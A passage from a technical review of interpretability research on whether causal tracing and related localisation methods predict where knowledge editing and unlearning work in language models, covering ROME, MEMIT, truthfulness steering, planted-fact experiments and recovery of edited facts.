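| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing improves predictions of edit success by 0.1 percentage points. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit layers between 4 and 9. Tracing placed many of the 652 facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing worked on those facts too.

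The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves very little for tracing to explain. More importantly, ROME can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, so its success at layer 6 is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

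The conclusion also held in tests where this ceiling would not explain it. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with reworded prompts and with a score for whether an edit left similar facts unchanged (after an edit to which country Paris is in, the model should still place Marseille in France). They also tried a second dataset, a second model (GPT-2 XL), and localisation by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. Tracing was no better a guide in any of these tests, or for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

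### Four altered editing problems

ROME and tracing might disagree only because ROME inserts a false answer while tracing restores a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four editing problems closer to tracing. In their example, the original problem is to make the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden".

| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
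|---|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Produce the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Hidden by noise | Make "Spain" more likely |

They combined each problem with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of either one MLP layer or five adjacent ones. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left far more variance unexplained than in the original test, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

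Tracing helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. The effect was statistically significant but too small to be useful for choosing a layer. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy subject, because the other editing problems test the remaining differences between editing and tracing. Fact forcing has little practical use, since it trains a model to answer a question whose subject is obscured by noise. Fact erasure is much closer to what someone removing hazardous knowledge wants to do, and tracing was almost no help with it.

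### What causal tracing measures

Layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues therefore suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that training happens to use some of them. They admit this is puzzling, because transformer layers are not interchangeable and swapping them does great damage.

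Causal tracing measures information in the representations that pass through a model, not what its weights store. In the toy model, restoring the output of head B brings back "Paris", so B would have a large tracing effect even though the MLP stores the capital. Tracing can therefore correctly show where information passes and still be a poor guide to which weights to change. It did help with choosing which token's representation to edit. Tracing effects in the early and middle layers are largest at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the representation there than at other tokens.

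The study covers only MLP layers, short factual prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. An attention head might be harder to replace than an MLP layer because it is smaller and has to read from the right token, so the result might not hold for heads.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran the corresponding test on heads. They started from inference-time intervention, a method for making a model's answers more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and questions from TruthfulQA.

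The method keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate truthfulness probes, a selection rule that Yin and colleagues also tried. Whenever the model writes a token, it then changes each selected head's output to

$$z_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h u_h$$

where $u_h$ is the direction from the head's average output on untruthful answers to its average on truthful ones, $\sigma_h$ is the spread of its outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Two judge models rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. The main score was the product of the two ratings.

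Wang and Veitch compared the 16 selected heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The selected heads scored much higher ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the selected heads are special.

But the choice of heads and the vectors added to them both depend on the same activations. If a head's activations barely distinguish true answers from false ones, its probe does badly and its vector is mostly noise. The random heads may have failed because their vectors were poor, and better vectors might have worked at the same heads.

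To find out, Wang and Veitch trained the edit instead of computing it from averages. They used 6,560 pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, and adjusted the model to make the truthful answer in each pair relatively more likely. In each layer, the trained edit adds

$$\langle a, z \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_{O,h}\, b_h$$

to the residual stream, where $S$ is the set of chosen heads in the layer and $z$ is the outputs of all the layer's heads joined into one vector. Training sets the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. The vector $b_h$ does the same job as the fixed vector in the simple method, while the product $\langle a, z \rangle$ adjusts the strength at each token. For comparison, they trained the same kind of edit on every head in the model. They call this tuning the whole model, although it changes only the attention layers' output projections.

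The trained edit on the 16 selected heads worked far better than the simple method and about as well as editing every head. The same edit often did just as well on the 16 random heads that had seemed useless under the simple method.

Sixteen heads might be enough to control almost anything, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of them, editing the single head worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the 24 are representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430.

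The result for single heads needs two qualifications. First, the formula restricts $b_h$ to the chosen head but leaves $a$ free to respond to all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit writes through one head but reads from many, and is less local than "a single head" suggests. Second, 19 of the 24 heads did not match full tuning, so the choice of head matters when an edit is limited to one, but the probe was a poor guide to which heads would work.

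### From a working edit to a located behaviour

The usual argument from editing can be set out in three steps:

1. An edit confined to these heads makes the model more truthful.
2. The edit would probably have failed if truthfulness were located somewhere else.
3. Truthfulness is therefore probably located in these heads.

Wang and Veitch confirmed the argument's starting observation. But the argument is wrong because it assumes that edits elsewhere would fail, and theirs often succeeded.

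A rough calculation shows how much evidence a successful edit still provides about location. Suppose that truthfulness is located in one head, that an edit there always works, and that an edit to any other head works 5 times in 24. A success at some head then multiplies the odds that it is the right one by 24/5, or 4.8. If all 1,024 heads are equally likely at the start, the odds rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. A success with a set of 16 heads changes the odds even less, because random sets of that size often succeed.

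Comparing the selected heads with random ones is a natural check, but it works only if the editing method can find a good edit at any head where one exists. The heads selected by inference-time intervention easily beat random heads, but their advantage disappeared when the edit improved. A margin over random heads can therefore reflect how easily one method finds a good edit at the selected heads.

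Even an edit that worked at only one head would show only that the head can control the behaviour, as with the memory head that Yu and colleagues reversed. Wang and Veitch point out that "localised" can mean only that an edit at a given place changes the behaviour, which any successful edit shows by definition. In the strongest sense, it means that the place is unique or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require localisation in this stronger sense.

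A powerful edit may add behaviour instead of revealing it. Every head writes to the same residual stream, so a trained vector can probably push the model towards more careful answers from many places, whichever heads the model normally relies on. If so, the edit's success at random heads is not evidence against the selected ones, but the edit cannot be used as evidence for them either. Wang and Veitch write that truthfulness does not appear to be localisable, which goes further than their experiments support, because they never switched the heads off. Zeroing heads avoids this particular problem because it cannot teach the model anything new. For example, Bair and colleagues found losses on mathematics when they switched off five heads, and no training was involved that could have caused them.

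Truthfulness is also a general tendency that affects every answer, so one well-chosen intervention may be enough to shift it. An edit to the capital of France, by contrast, has to leave the capital of Japan unchanged, and fewer places might allow such a selective change. The GPT-J results weaken this argument because ROME rewrote single facts at nearly every layer it was tried on, but ROME edits MLPs rather than attention heads. Neither study tested whether random heads are good enough for editing single facts.

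When Wang and Veitch compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, as in a multiple-choice test, the probe-selected heads still did slightly better than random ones, even with the trained edit. They suggest that these heads could have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they don't regard the difference as rigorous evidence.

### Implications for LoFiT

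Yin and colleagues also judged heads by how well tuning them works. LoFiT's final edit resembles Wang and Veitch's with the strength held constant. The results are fairly consistent, since heads chosen by scaling factors outperform random ones by only about four points.

That four-point margin could mean that the selected heads have a special role in the task, or that they are easier to train with a few hundred examples and a simple edit. More training or a more flexible edit would help distinguish these explanations, because the margin should shrink if it comes only from ease of training. LoFiT's practical value is the same either way, since someone with little data benefits from heads that are easy to train, whatever the reason.

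Accuracy on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE fell when Yin and colleagues tuned heads selected for another task. General ease of training cannot explain this drop. But a head could be easy to train for one particular task because it reads from a useful token or sits in a convenient layer, even if it stores nothing that the task requires.

### Unlearning when the location is known

When a test of localisation fails, it is always possible that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, dealt with this by choosing the place themselves. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and invented facts about fictional authors. They located value vectors, the fixed vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream when active.

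The first experiment compared three existing localisation methods with random selection. Unlearning could change only 10% of the value vectors, either those that a method ranked highest or a random set. The random set gave a better balance between forgetting the chosen facts and keeping the rest. On a scale where 1 is best, it scored 0.529 in Llama, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 in OLMo, against 0.508 to 0.542.

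For the controlled experiment, they first trained a model on the facts it was supposed to keep. They then taught it the facts to be forgotten while allowing only a random 10% of the value vectors to change, so they knew which weights stored the new facts. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. *LACUNA*, a 2026 test set built on the same principle, notes that the location has to be fixed in advance because checking one localisation method against another measures only whether the two agree.

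Knowing the true location made no statistically significant difference across four unlearning methods, two models and five random seeds (all p-values were above 0.3). With one common method in Llama, changing the right vectors scored 0.619 and changing the wrong ones scored 0.625. Lee and colleagues also trained each MLP layer to reproduce the output of the model that had never learned the facts. The wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones.

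The experiment is strong evidence that unlearning doesn't have to change the weights that hold the facts. But it is a fairly weak test of whether location matters, because both sets of vectors were random samples from the whole model. Every layer probably contained many of each, so the wrong vectors were never far from the right ones. A test with facts confined to one layer or a few heads could give a different result. Lee and colleagues also scored the models by their outputs, and an edit in the wrong place might hide a fact without removing it. Guo and colleagues, for instance, found that edits to the MLPs involved in looking up facts were more robust than edits to parts found by tracing the output.

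Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, reached a similar result with 36 invented facts. They controlled which set of parameters each fact was trained into, and a localisation score identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet unlearning a fact worked better where it was stored in only 17 of the 36 cases. Changing LoRA, a set of small added matrices, gave the better result for 35 facts, so one way of changing the model may be better almost regardless of storage. The best parameters also depended on the unlearning method. When Qian and colleagues selected parameters separately for two closely related methods, the selections overlapped by only about 0.14, where 1 would mean identical sets.

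*Where Identity Lives* (2026) is one counterexample. It describes removing knowledge of particular people from models that process both images and text. Changing the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects was the only option that produced substantial forgetting while keeping most other knowledge. Changing middle-ranked layers removed too little, and changing random or bottom-ranked layers destroyed knowledge the model was meant to keep. The attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but updating them barely reduced what the model knew about the people. Tracing therefore identified the right MLP layers to change but was a poor guide to choosing between MLPs and attention.

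Results can also differ between model families. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections of AI agents to decide which parts of a model to edit. In a Qwen model, the localised edit met all the study's criteria with each of three random seeds. The same approach led to collapse in Gemma and Nemo models, eroded existing abilities in OLMo-3 and gave unstable results in Phi-4.

### Layer sweeps in diffusion language models

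Most language models generate text from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether tracing and editing work the same way in two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. As in left-to-right models, causal tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They then applied MEMIT to a sliding window of four layers and compared the success of the edits at each position with the tracing effects in the same layers.

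In LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had declined. Poor localisation is unlikely to be the reason, since two other methods, one based on gradients and one on switching MLPs off, agreed closely with tracing in both models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. So several localisation methods can agree with one another and still fail to predict where edits work.

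LLaDA's correlation of 0.98 is compatible with the GPT-J result because it compares layers after averaging over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing can identify which layer suits a *particular* fact. Tracing may well find a good region for facts in general without helping to choose a layer for an individual fact. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so the correlations rest on fewer independent observations than the number of windows suggests.

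Tracing was a reasonable but imperfect guide to which token to edit. In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT, tracing effects were strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token. Park and Jo therefore chose where to edit by trying the options.

A good location wasn't enough to make an edit work either. Edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% of the time when it was four tokens long. LLaDA fills in a long answer gradually, and the MEMIT edit had been optimised only for a completely blank answer. Park and Jo kept the same layers but included partly filled answers in the optimisation, which raised the success rate to 73%.

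### Sign errors in mathematics

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (November 2026), Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar compared models instead of layers. They studied calculations in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did everything else correctly. The errors came from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, working on matrix determinants and integration by parts. They decoded each layer's internal vector to find where the model most strongly favoured the sign it wrote. For 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task, this was in the last quarter of the layers.

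They then subtracted a direction representing "minus" at selected late layers. In held-out errors, this changed between 4% and 93% of the wrongly written minus signs. Phi-4 had the lowest rates, although its errors were the most consistently late, at 97% for determinants and 100% for integration. Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi-4's resistance largely to redundancy. About 15 of its late layers contribute to the sign, and the wrong sign usually leads the right one by a wide margin. They also propose that edits work on layers that always push towards minus and fail on layers that amplify whichever sign is already ahead. Their results don't fit this well, since they classify the most steerable model, Llama 3.3 70B, as a pure amplifier. Switching off candidate attention heads one at a time made little difference to the sign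 in any of the models.

"The last quarter of the layers" is a very broad location, and all five models scored highly on it, so the comparison could hardly have found a correlation. Phi-4 does show that an edit can fail even when the behaviour has a consistent location. In Llama, where edits worked well, they also reversed 95% of the *correct* minus signs in the determinants and none of the correct plus signs, which means they acted on the direction for minus rather than the source of the error.

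### Locations that shift during training

Localisation identifies the important parts of a model before an edit, but those parts may change over the many steps of fine-tuning or unlearning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly located the parts used for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The important connections changed considerably, even for tasks the models could already do. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. Chen and colleagues relate this to the idea that attention handles skills and MLPs hold knowledge.

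Chen and colleagues then tested whether the original map could guide training. They trained only the 800 weight matrices identified as important for arithmetic in one run, and 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices in another. Both runs did better than training the whole model, but the located matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Training fewer parameters seems to have helped more than choosing the right ones. The located matrices did outperform random ones when the researchers selected a larger set, and also when the map came from a model that had already been fine-tuned. However, the second approach requires fine-tuning the model before choosing which matrices to train.

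The results for hazardous knowledge were slightly more favourable to localisation. After unlearning on WMDP biology, accuracy was 26.4% when Chen and colleagues changed the located parts and 28.4% when they changed random ones. On a separate science test, which covered knowledge the model was supposed to keep, accuracy was 45.7% and 44.1% respectively. For a simple pattern-copying skill, the corresponding differences were less than one point. Chen and colleagues conclude that localisation only appears to work in unlearning because MLPs, which hold most of the knowledge, change slowly. The two-point difference on WMDP is weak evidence for such a general explanation, particularly when both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

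*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used causal tracing on true and false statements to compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found almost no change in which layers and token positions mattered. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after training had correlations of about 0.98 or higher on every dataset. The trained model could nearly always use internal vectors copied from the original model, but copying in the other direction often failed, so training had kept the old representations of the facts and added new ones.

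The two findings are compatible because Du and colleagues looked at a much coarser scale. Their tracing restored the whole residual stream at each layer and position, so one head could have replaced another in the same layer without changing the map. They also set the lower half of the range of effects to zero before comparing the maps, which hides changes among the weaker locations. A list of layers might therefore remain useful after further training even if a list of heads does not. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing the mathematics heads that Nam and colleagues found in one version of Llama 3.1 8B with those that Bair and colleagues found in another.

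## Whether an edit removes the fact or hides it

In the editing experiments, an edit counted as a success when the model gave the new answer, but a model can do that while still storing the old one. Suppose an experimenter edits the toy model until it names Rome as the capital of France. The model would answer "Rome" to an ordinary prompt whether the edit replaced the MLP's link from France to Paris or left that link intact and added a stronger signal for Rome somewhere else.

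The difference matters for localisation because, if someone can still get "Paris" out of the edited model, the fact was probably not stored only in the edited location, and it may not have been stored there at all.

### Old answers that come back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when other text precedes the prompt. They tested seven editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models. The preceding text always mentioned the old answer.

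On CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing edits, the edited Llama preferred the new answer on 95% to 100% of ordinary prompts. With the added text, the old answer returned in 38% to 62% of cases after ROME edits, 37% to 53% after MEMIT edits, and 35% to 73% after edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method, depending on the kind of text.

These figures overstate how often edits fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from facts that had already reverted after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method. The model might also be copying the old answer from the added text instead of remembering it. A control in which the added text mentions another wrong answer, such as Madrid, would show how much of the effect is copying.

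Attention in the later layers was largely responsible for the return. Xie and colleagues read each head's contribution through the model's vocabulary and found a few late heads that strongly promoted the old answer. The six they examined in Llama after ROME edits were all in the last nine of its 32 layers, and five of these were also among the heads they examined after MEMIT edits. They then set the output of the prominent heads to zero:

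| Model and edit | Old answer, heads on | Old answer, heads off | New answer, heads on | New answer, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 56.9% | 37.4% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ROME | 57.8% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.5% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 26.1% |

The heads clearly help bring the old answer back, but they are not the only cause, because even without them the old answer stayed more likely than the new one. The size of the drop is hard to judge without a comparison with random late heads, particularly since Xie and colleagues chose these heads for promoting the old answer.

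They also conclude that parts of the heads' output matrices encode the original knowledge. In four of the six Llama heads, a tenth of the matrix's components was enough to put the old answer among the head's top five words in 63% to 73% of cases. But how strongly each component contributes depends on the head's input, so the matrix may let a head write "Paris" without linking Paris to France. In the early layers, the old answer also ranked below the new one at the subject's last token, where it should be found under the usual account of recall. This ranking fits copying from the added text at least as well as a surviving memory.

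Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern after unlearning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to stop answering questions about particular subjects, then kept 50 questions that the model declined when asked alone but answered when also given a specially optimised piece of text. Late heads again promoted the original answer. Removing the most important tenth of the components in those heads lowered the answer's probability from 54% to 29%. These 50 cases show that unlearning can leave an answer recoverable, but they don't measure how often this happens.

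### A mask that undoes edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed by redirecting attention and leave the old fact in place. Their evidence comes from a binary mask over the individual weights of an edited MLP matrix. A zero in the mask deletes the whole weight, including its value from before the edit.

For ROME, they edited 3,000 facts separately, which gave 3,000 edited matrices, and trained one mask to work on all of them. Leaving aside a constant that weights the first term, the loss is

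$$D + \max(0,\; s - 0.1) + \max(0,\; 3 - r)$$

where $D$ measures how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the original model, $s$ is the share of weights deleted, and $r$ is the log probability of the old answer minus that of the new one. The second term penalises the mask only when it deletes more than 10% of the weights. The last term disappears once the old answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one.

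They then applied the mask to edited facts that were not used to train it. After ROME edits, the mask made the old answer more likely than the new one for 82% of these facts in GPT-2 XL, 79% in Llama 3.2 3B and 68% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For MEMIT the figures were 74%, 78% and 70%. Without the mask, the old answer was more likely in at most 7% of cases. The ROME mask also worked for 77% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama when its training had excluded their kinds of relation. One mask cannot contain the answers for so many facts it was not trained on, so most of the old facts must have survived in the edited models.

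They need not have survived in a different place, however. ROME changes a matrix by adding to it. With $k$ as the key for the subject, $v$ as the old value and $v^*$ as the new one, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W + (v^* - v)\,w^{\top}, \qquad w^{\top}k = 1$$

so that $W'k = v^*$. The original matrix $W$ is still part of the sum. If a change in the prompt turns the key into $k'$, the output becomes $W k' + (w^{\top}k')(v^* - v)$. Should $w^{\top}k'$ fall from 1 to 0.2, only a fifth of the edit gets through, and $W$ may again supply something close to the old value. An old answer can therefore return from the same matrix that the experimenter edited. It could also come from other layers, and a successful reversal does not distinguish between the two.

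Holmov and colleagues explain the reversals by measuring what each layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP added 4.55 to the new answer's score, compared with 0.13 for the original fact in the unedited model. Attention in later layers then added much more to the new answer than it normally adds to a true one, while later MLPs behaved much as before. In Llama, most of the extra contribution from attention came from layers 19 to 21. The mask removed both the large contribution at the edited layer and the later attention spikes, after which the old answer could outscore the new one.

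Calling this "overattention" goes slightly beyond these measurements. A head's contribution can grow because the head attends more to the subject or because the subject's vector now carries a stronger signal. Holmov and colleagues measured the contribution to the answer, which rises in both cases. Earlier work that they cite found unusually large attention weights on edited subjects, so both effects may occur. In the toy model, heads B and C could work exactly as before but carry a stronger signal for "Rome" in place of the one for "Paris".

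They also tested whether ROME needs the weights that the mask deletes. With the mask in place while ROME computed each edit, the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%. ROME evidently has trouble producing the usual signal without these weights, but they aren't strictly necessary, since more than a third of the edits still worked. Part of the fall could also come from damaging the matrix that ROME works with, and testing a random mask of the same size would show how much.

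### Recovery through the input alone

The mask changes the edited weights, so it may repair the model instead of revealing what the model still knows. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, a November preprint, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged. They trained a single short prefix, shared across many facts, that makes an edited model answer as it did before the edit. They tested the prefix on facts not used to train it, with five editing methods in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B.

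On average, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of these facts. Holmov and colleagues' mask, which Baser and colleagues retrained for comparison, restored it for 73%. This replication is useful because, of the five methods used to edit the models, three were variants designed to limit side effects and a fourth was designed to remove the old knowledge first. A version of the prefix made of ordinary text restored the prediction for 49%, so even someone who can only type into a model could recover many of the old answers.

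The prefix is much better evidence of surviving knowledge than text that mentions the old answer, because it contains nothing specific to the unseen facts. However, between 3% and 15% of the edits had not worked in the first place, and the score counts any match with the original model, even when the original model was wrong. These two factors could explain only part of an 80% recovery rate.

Baser and colleagues also measured how much the MEMIT change contributed at the edited layers. The prefix reduced this contribution by 64% to 87% because it altered the keys, much as in the ROME equation above. But the reduction was similar for facts that did not come back, so weakening the edit is not enough to bring a fact back. When the old answer returned, its probability rose in the later layers at about the same stage as in the unedited model.

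The prefix also raised unedited models' average accuracy on the facts, from 36% to 55% when another language model judged the replies and from 21% to 51% under a stricter rule that the reply must begin with the expected answer. The larger gain under the strict rule suggests that the prefix works partly by getting models to reply in the expected format. But the judged accuracy rose too, so ordinary prompts probably fail to retrieve many of the facts that these models store.

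Two further studies are consistent with an edit being a concentrated addition. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) recovered the original model's predictions after ROME edits by approximating the edited matrix without its dominant components. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that further training erases edited facts sooner than facts from the original training. It suggests, without testing this directly, that edited facts sit in the changed layer while original facts are spread over several.

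### Editing the lookup

Editing a fact at its source may still work despite these failures. Guo and colleagues tried this by changing only the lookup MLPs. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods, which select the parts of the model that most affect the output, tend to find parts that only extract the fact.

They worked with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. One dataset linked 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. To find the MLPs that look up an athlete's sport, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the MLPs where accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. They could not use probes this way for CounterFact, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. Instead, they found the heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer's score, and then the MLPs that affect it *through* those components.

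They fine-tuned only the selected parts, and gave the lookup, the traced parts and a random selection the same number of trainable weights. In one experiment they tried to remove the sport of every basketball player. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

| Parts changed | Basketball players, original format | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
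| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Parts found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Parts found by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the model could not name the sport in the original format but chose it correctly in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup avoided this, but it was only nine points better than training the whole model, so most of its advantage in the table is over methods that localise poorly. All the athletes in this experiment share one answer, so the model could succeed by avoiding the word "basketball". The 11% score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, which suggests that the model partly relied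 on avoiding the word.

Changing the sports of 16 or 64 athletes from all three groups is a fairer test, since no single word is the right answer for every athlete. Every option in the main comparison did well in the original format. In multiple choice, models with an edited lookup gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten sports after edits to the parts found by output tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time. Edits that trained the whole model, all the MLPs, random MLPs or random parts also gave competitive results, so the relearning test is stronger evidence against output tracing than for the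 lookup in particular.

For CounterFact, the researchers edited 16 or 64 facts, and in another version they edited 64 in four batches. Edits to the lookup carried over best to multiple choice and to reworded prompts, except in the batched version, where edits to random parts did better on reworded prompts. Relearning recovered no more than 7% of the facts after any of the methods, so it could not distinguish between them on this dataset.

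The probes give some evidence of what remained in the models. After edits to the traced parts, a probe in the early layers could still read the edited athletes' original sport almost perfectly. The probe read it least often after edits to the lookup, but this comparison somewhat favours the lookup because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose those layers. In Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model or random MLPs did about as well as editing the lookup.

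### Support and challenges since 2024

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, support changing the weights where knowledge is stored. They identified hundreds of vectors in the weights of two open models, each encoding a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

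The main evidence on the other side is a controlled experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which knowing the true location made no difference to unlearning. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Lee and colleagues tested with direct questions, on which Guo and colleagues also found little difference. Guo and colleagues found a large difference only when the format changed. Running the multiple-choice and relearning tests on Lee and colleagues' models would be informative.

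Qian and colleagues reject the idea that edits should target the weights where knowledge is stored. Their method ranks groups of weights by how much the planned update should reduce the unwanted answers, minus the expected damage to other behaviour. It did better on average than ten other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. This may well be the better way to get a good unlearning score, but a ranking based on suppressing answers could favour weights that extract the facts over weights that store them, which is the problem Guo and colleagues were trying to avoid.

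Resistance to relearning is also an imperfect sign that a fact has been removed. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) found that this resistance depended on attention components in a small transformer trained on a simple word-pair task. A model may therefore resist relearning because attention now blocks the answer, even if the MLPs are unchanged. Fast relearning is easier to interpret, because it suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model regained its knowledge within 50 training steps after ordinary unlearning, compared with 350 for a model trained to keep that knowledge in a removable part of the network.

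### Heads that extract an answer

The distinction between lookup and extraction is a problem for masks on heads. In the toy model, a removal mask should rank heads B and C first, but switching them off leaves the capital in the MLP. Another head might then learn to extract it after a little retraining.

Guo and colleagues found some evidence that fitted masks disproportionately edit extraction. They trained binary masks over individual weights to edit CounterFact facts. When the mask covered the whole model, it deleted 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs. When it was limited to the parts found by attribution patching, the figures were 0.60% and 0.12%. Masks limited to the parts found by causal tracing did not show this pattern, at 0.11% and 0.13%. The lookup MLPs are about 40 times as large as the extraction heads, so the whole-model mask still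 deleted more weights from the lookup in total. A mask with multipliers only on heads cannot edit the lookup MLPs.

Switching off the top-ranked heads can cause a large fall in accuracy even when the fact is fully intact in the MLPs. For hazardous knowledge, a useful check would be to leave those heads off, retrain the rest of the model on half of the facts and test it on the other half. If the model quickly recovered answers unrelated to the facts used for retraining, the heads probably helped retrieve the knowledge rather than store it.

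## Models trained to store knowledge in a known place

Nobody knows where a fact sits in an ordinary language model, so researchers can only check localisation methods against each other. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem when testing unlearning by planting facts in chosen weights. Other researchers have used the same idea to score localisation methods against known locations, and to collect unwanted knowledge in parts of a model that they can later delete.

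### Planted sentences

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) devised one of the first such tests in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, too late to appear in the training data of their GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, chose 1% or 0.1% of the MLP value vectors at random, and trained only those until the model could recite the sentence. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons a localisation method should find.

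They compared five methods. One ranks neurons by their activations, one by a gradient-based measure, and one by switching neurons off one at a time. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, fit a mask over the neurons while the model's weights stay frozen. Slimming uses an L1 penalty, much as LoFiT does for heads, and Hard Concrete uses random gates like those that Voita and colleagues trained. They scored each method by recall, the share of the planted neurons it selects.

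Both masks clearly beat the other methods. When knowledge was planted in 0.1% of the neurons, the top 0.5% in Hard Concrete's ranking included more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models. A random selection of that size would include about 0.5% of them. This is good direct evidence that a fitted mask can find a known location, though only roughly. The selection is five times the size of the planted set, so at 80% recall only about one in six selected neurons is a planted one.

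Chang and colleagues then applied the methods to passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as poems, Bible verses and postal addresses. Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that each method ranked highest in each layer and measured how much less of the text the model reproduced. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target passage and on the other memorised passages.

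| Method | GPT-2 XL, target | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9B, target | Pythia 6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
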